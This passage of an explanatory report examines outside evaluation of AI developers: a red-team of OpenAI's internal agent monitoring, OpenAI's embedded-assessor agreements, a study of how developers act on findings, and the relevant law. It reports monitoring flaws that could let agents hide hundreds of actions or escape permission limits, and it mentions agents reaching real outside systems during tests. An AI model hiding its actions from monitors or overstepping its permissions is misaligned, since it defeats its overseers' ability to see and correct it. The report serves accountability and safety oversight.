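Investigators who work on site may still have too little time. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially got two days on site and eventually six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Mother Jones is a critical source, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but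 the investigators themselves acknowledged the agents' weaknesses.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitors' instructions and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

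They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or get around the monitoring. An ordinary test before release can't answer either question. Coverage matters because a detector that catches 90% of bad actions but runs on only half of sessions catches 45% of bad actions overall, if they are spread evenly across sessions. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on the day the review ended.

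The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another could have let Codex agents escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The second matters especially for a plugin platform, where permission limits are supposed to hold even when the model misbehaves.

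OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the repairs, and they had examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it. Their work is strong evidence that the earlier system had serious gaps, but it tells us little about the system that replaced it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the reviewers, unlike in some previous evaluations, could not independently disclose the redactions. Keeping details of an unfixed security hole private is reasonable, but hiding the fact that something is missing is harder to justify, because readers then can't judge how complete the summary is. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

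OpenAI also required the evaluators to use its devices, which never left the premises, and to be accompanied on site. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. These precautions reduce that risk without restricting what the evaluators can examine, so they seem better than withholding information.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

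| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect it | Speaks only to staff OpenAI approves, unless OpenAI agrees to more |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
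| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the material Apollo will receive, including relevant code, training results and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

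Apollo has a harder time using what employees tell it. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence from its own staff.

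METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another review of the monitoring system, but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many old transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

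OpenAI can also request redactions from Transluce's report. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if these affect its conclusions. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which the reviewers could not disclose redactions. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, so no outside authority has to receive the full findings.

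Goodfire's work resembles consulting more than auditing, because the company will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. This may well make the models safer, and Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns, but an evaluator that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge the fix. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

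Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, who called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

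OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

The critics seem right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to that. Limited access can still produce useful findings, as it did in the summer pilot. For a plugin platform, however, what the assessments cover is a bigger problem than the restrictions on access. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so even four favourable reports would not show whether plugins misuse data, whether confirmation prompts appear when they should, or how often members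 of the public approve a harmful action.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

An evaluation protects the public only if somebody fixes what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence of such fixes in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse results about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

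Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A response could be a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

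Developers may have fixed some of the serious findings in that 86% without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator. Secrecy could make their record look worse than it is, particularly for security flaws. But customers deciding whether to trust a platform can't give credit for repairs they don't know about, and evaluators can't test them.

OpenAI's practice with gpt-oss suggests a modest remedy, in which developers would say publicly whether they had adopted each recommendation and, if not, why. For security flaws, they could publish a brief answer and send the full one to the evaluator, who would then test the repair. The Belfer study similarly recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, energy and finance.

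### What the law requires

Most AI laws of this kind apply to very large models, not to plugin platforms as such. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use outside assessors. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

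The emails that postmark-mcp exposed would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the California law, focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It could cover an agent that attacks computer networks, but it is unlikely to cover a plugin that copies mail or a chatbot that pays the wrong person. The law may not apply at all to a company that builds a plugin platform on another company's model, or to the plugins' developers.

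New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at developers of the largest models. Transformer reported in April that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had endorsed an Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, that would build on the California and New York laws by adding checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. Such a check is narrower than a test of the product, because a developer could pass it by following a weak policy.

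Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection when sued. This could encourage developers to seek certification, but it could also leave injured users worse off if a certifier's standards were too low. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. It would not itself have required developers to hire an auditor.

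The European Union's AI Act goes further than the California law in some respects. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, including by testing it against attacks. The developer may do this itself or use outsiders. The European Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over a release.

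Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI lists the code among the requirements its framework is meant to satisfy.

Besides its rules for large models, the AI Act has rules for high-risk uses of AI. For some of these uses, such as AI in certain medical devices, an outside body has to assess the product, so NPR's report in the autumn of 2026 that no laws mandated outside evaluations was too broad. A general-purpose plugin platform is not high-risk merely because it has plugins. If a company used one to screen job applicants, the system would count as high-risk, but its developer could usually carry out the assessment itself.

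The White House accord of September 2026 is broader but weaker. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can count an arrangement as independent assessment even though it chose the assessors and negotiated what they may see.

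Courts offer another kind of check. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are allegations, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no evaluator could get by asking, but it usually begins after the harm has occurred and may take years.

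### Dividing the work

Developers have sound reasons to do most of the testing themselves. They have the computing power, the conversation records and engineers who understand the product. They can also keep the details of an unpatched flaw secret. Bringing in more testers creates risks too. In tests run by AISI and Irregular, agents reached real outside systems. Outsiders can find out whether the developer's results deserve trust without repeating millions of sessions.

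Evaluators could check a sample of the developer's sessions. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 sessions without failures, and an evaluator picks 500 of them at random and reads the full records. If the developer's grader missed failures in 1% of the sessions, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. If the grader missed failures in only 0.1% of sessions, the chance falls to 39%. Reading the sample would take five people about two working days, at ten minutes a session. The evaluator must choose the sessions, because the developer could otherwise select the best ones. The evaluator must also be able to see what the plugins did.

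The need for secrecy justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but it is a poor reason to let the developer alone decide what the public learns. A government institute could receive the unredacted reports and state publicly whether they support the developer's claim. Institutes such as AISI already handle sensitive material and don't depend on a developer's fees. But politicians can change an institute's priorities or budget, and it may be no better than the developer at recognising a safe platform. Giving it the final say over every release would also concentrate a great deal of power in one office.

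The shortage of evaluators limits what any law can achieve. Suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and each release needs four specialist teams for 20 business days. That comes to 4,800 team-days a year, or about 22 teams working full time. A few dozen organisations might just manage this, but they would have little capacity left for plugins, embedded work or tests after each update.

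Some of the checking doesn't require AI specialists. If a platform's safety depends on a spending limit enforced by ordinary software, a conventional security firm can check that every payment passes through the limit. Many more people know how to do this than how to test a model for hidden goals. Regulators could therefore require outside checks of permissions and payment controls sooner than checks of a model's character, and apply them to platforms of any size.

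Requiring a 20-day review before any change is released could also do harm. Users of ChatGPT Agent would have been worse off if OpenAI had needed a month instead of a day to release its repair. A sensible rule would let developers release urgent repairs immediately and have an evaluator test them afterwards, but require the test first whenever a change gives the chatbot new powers, such as access to payments.
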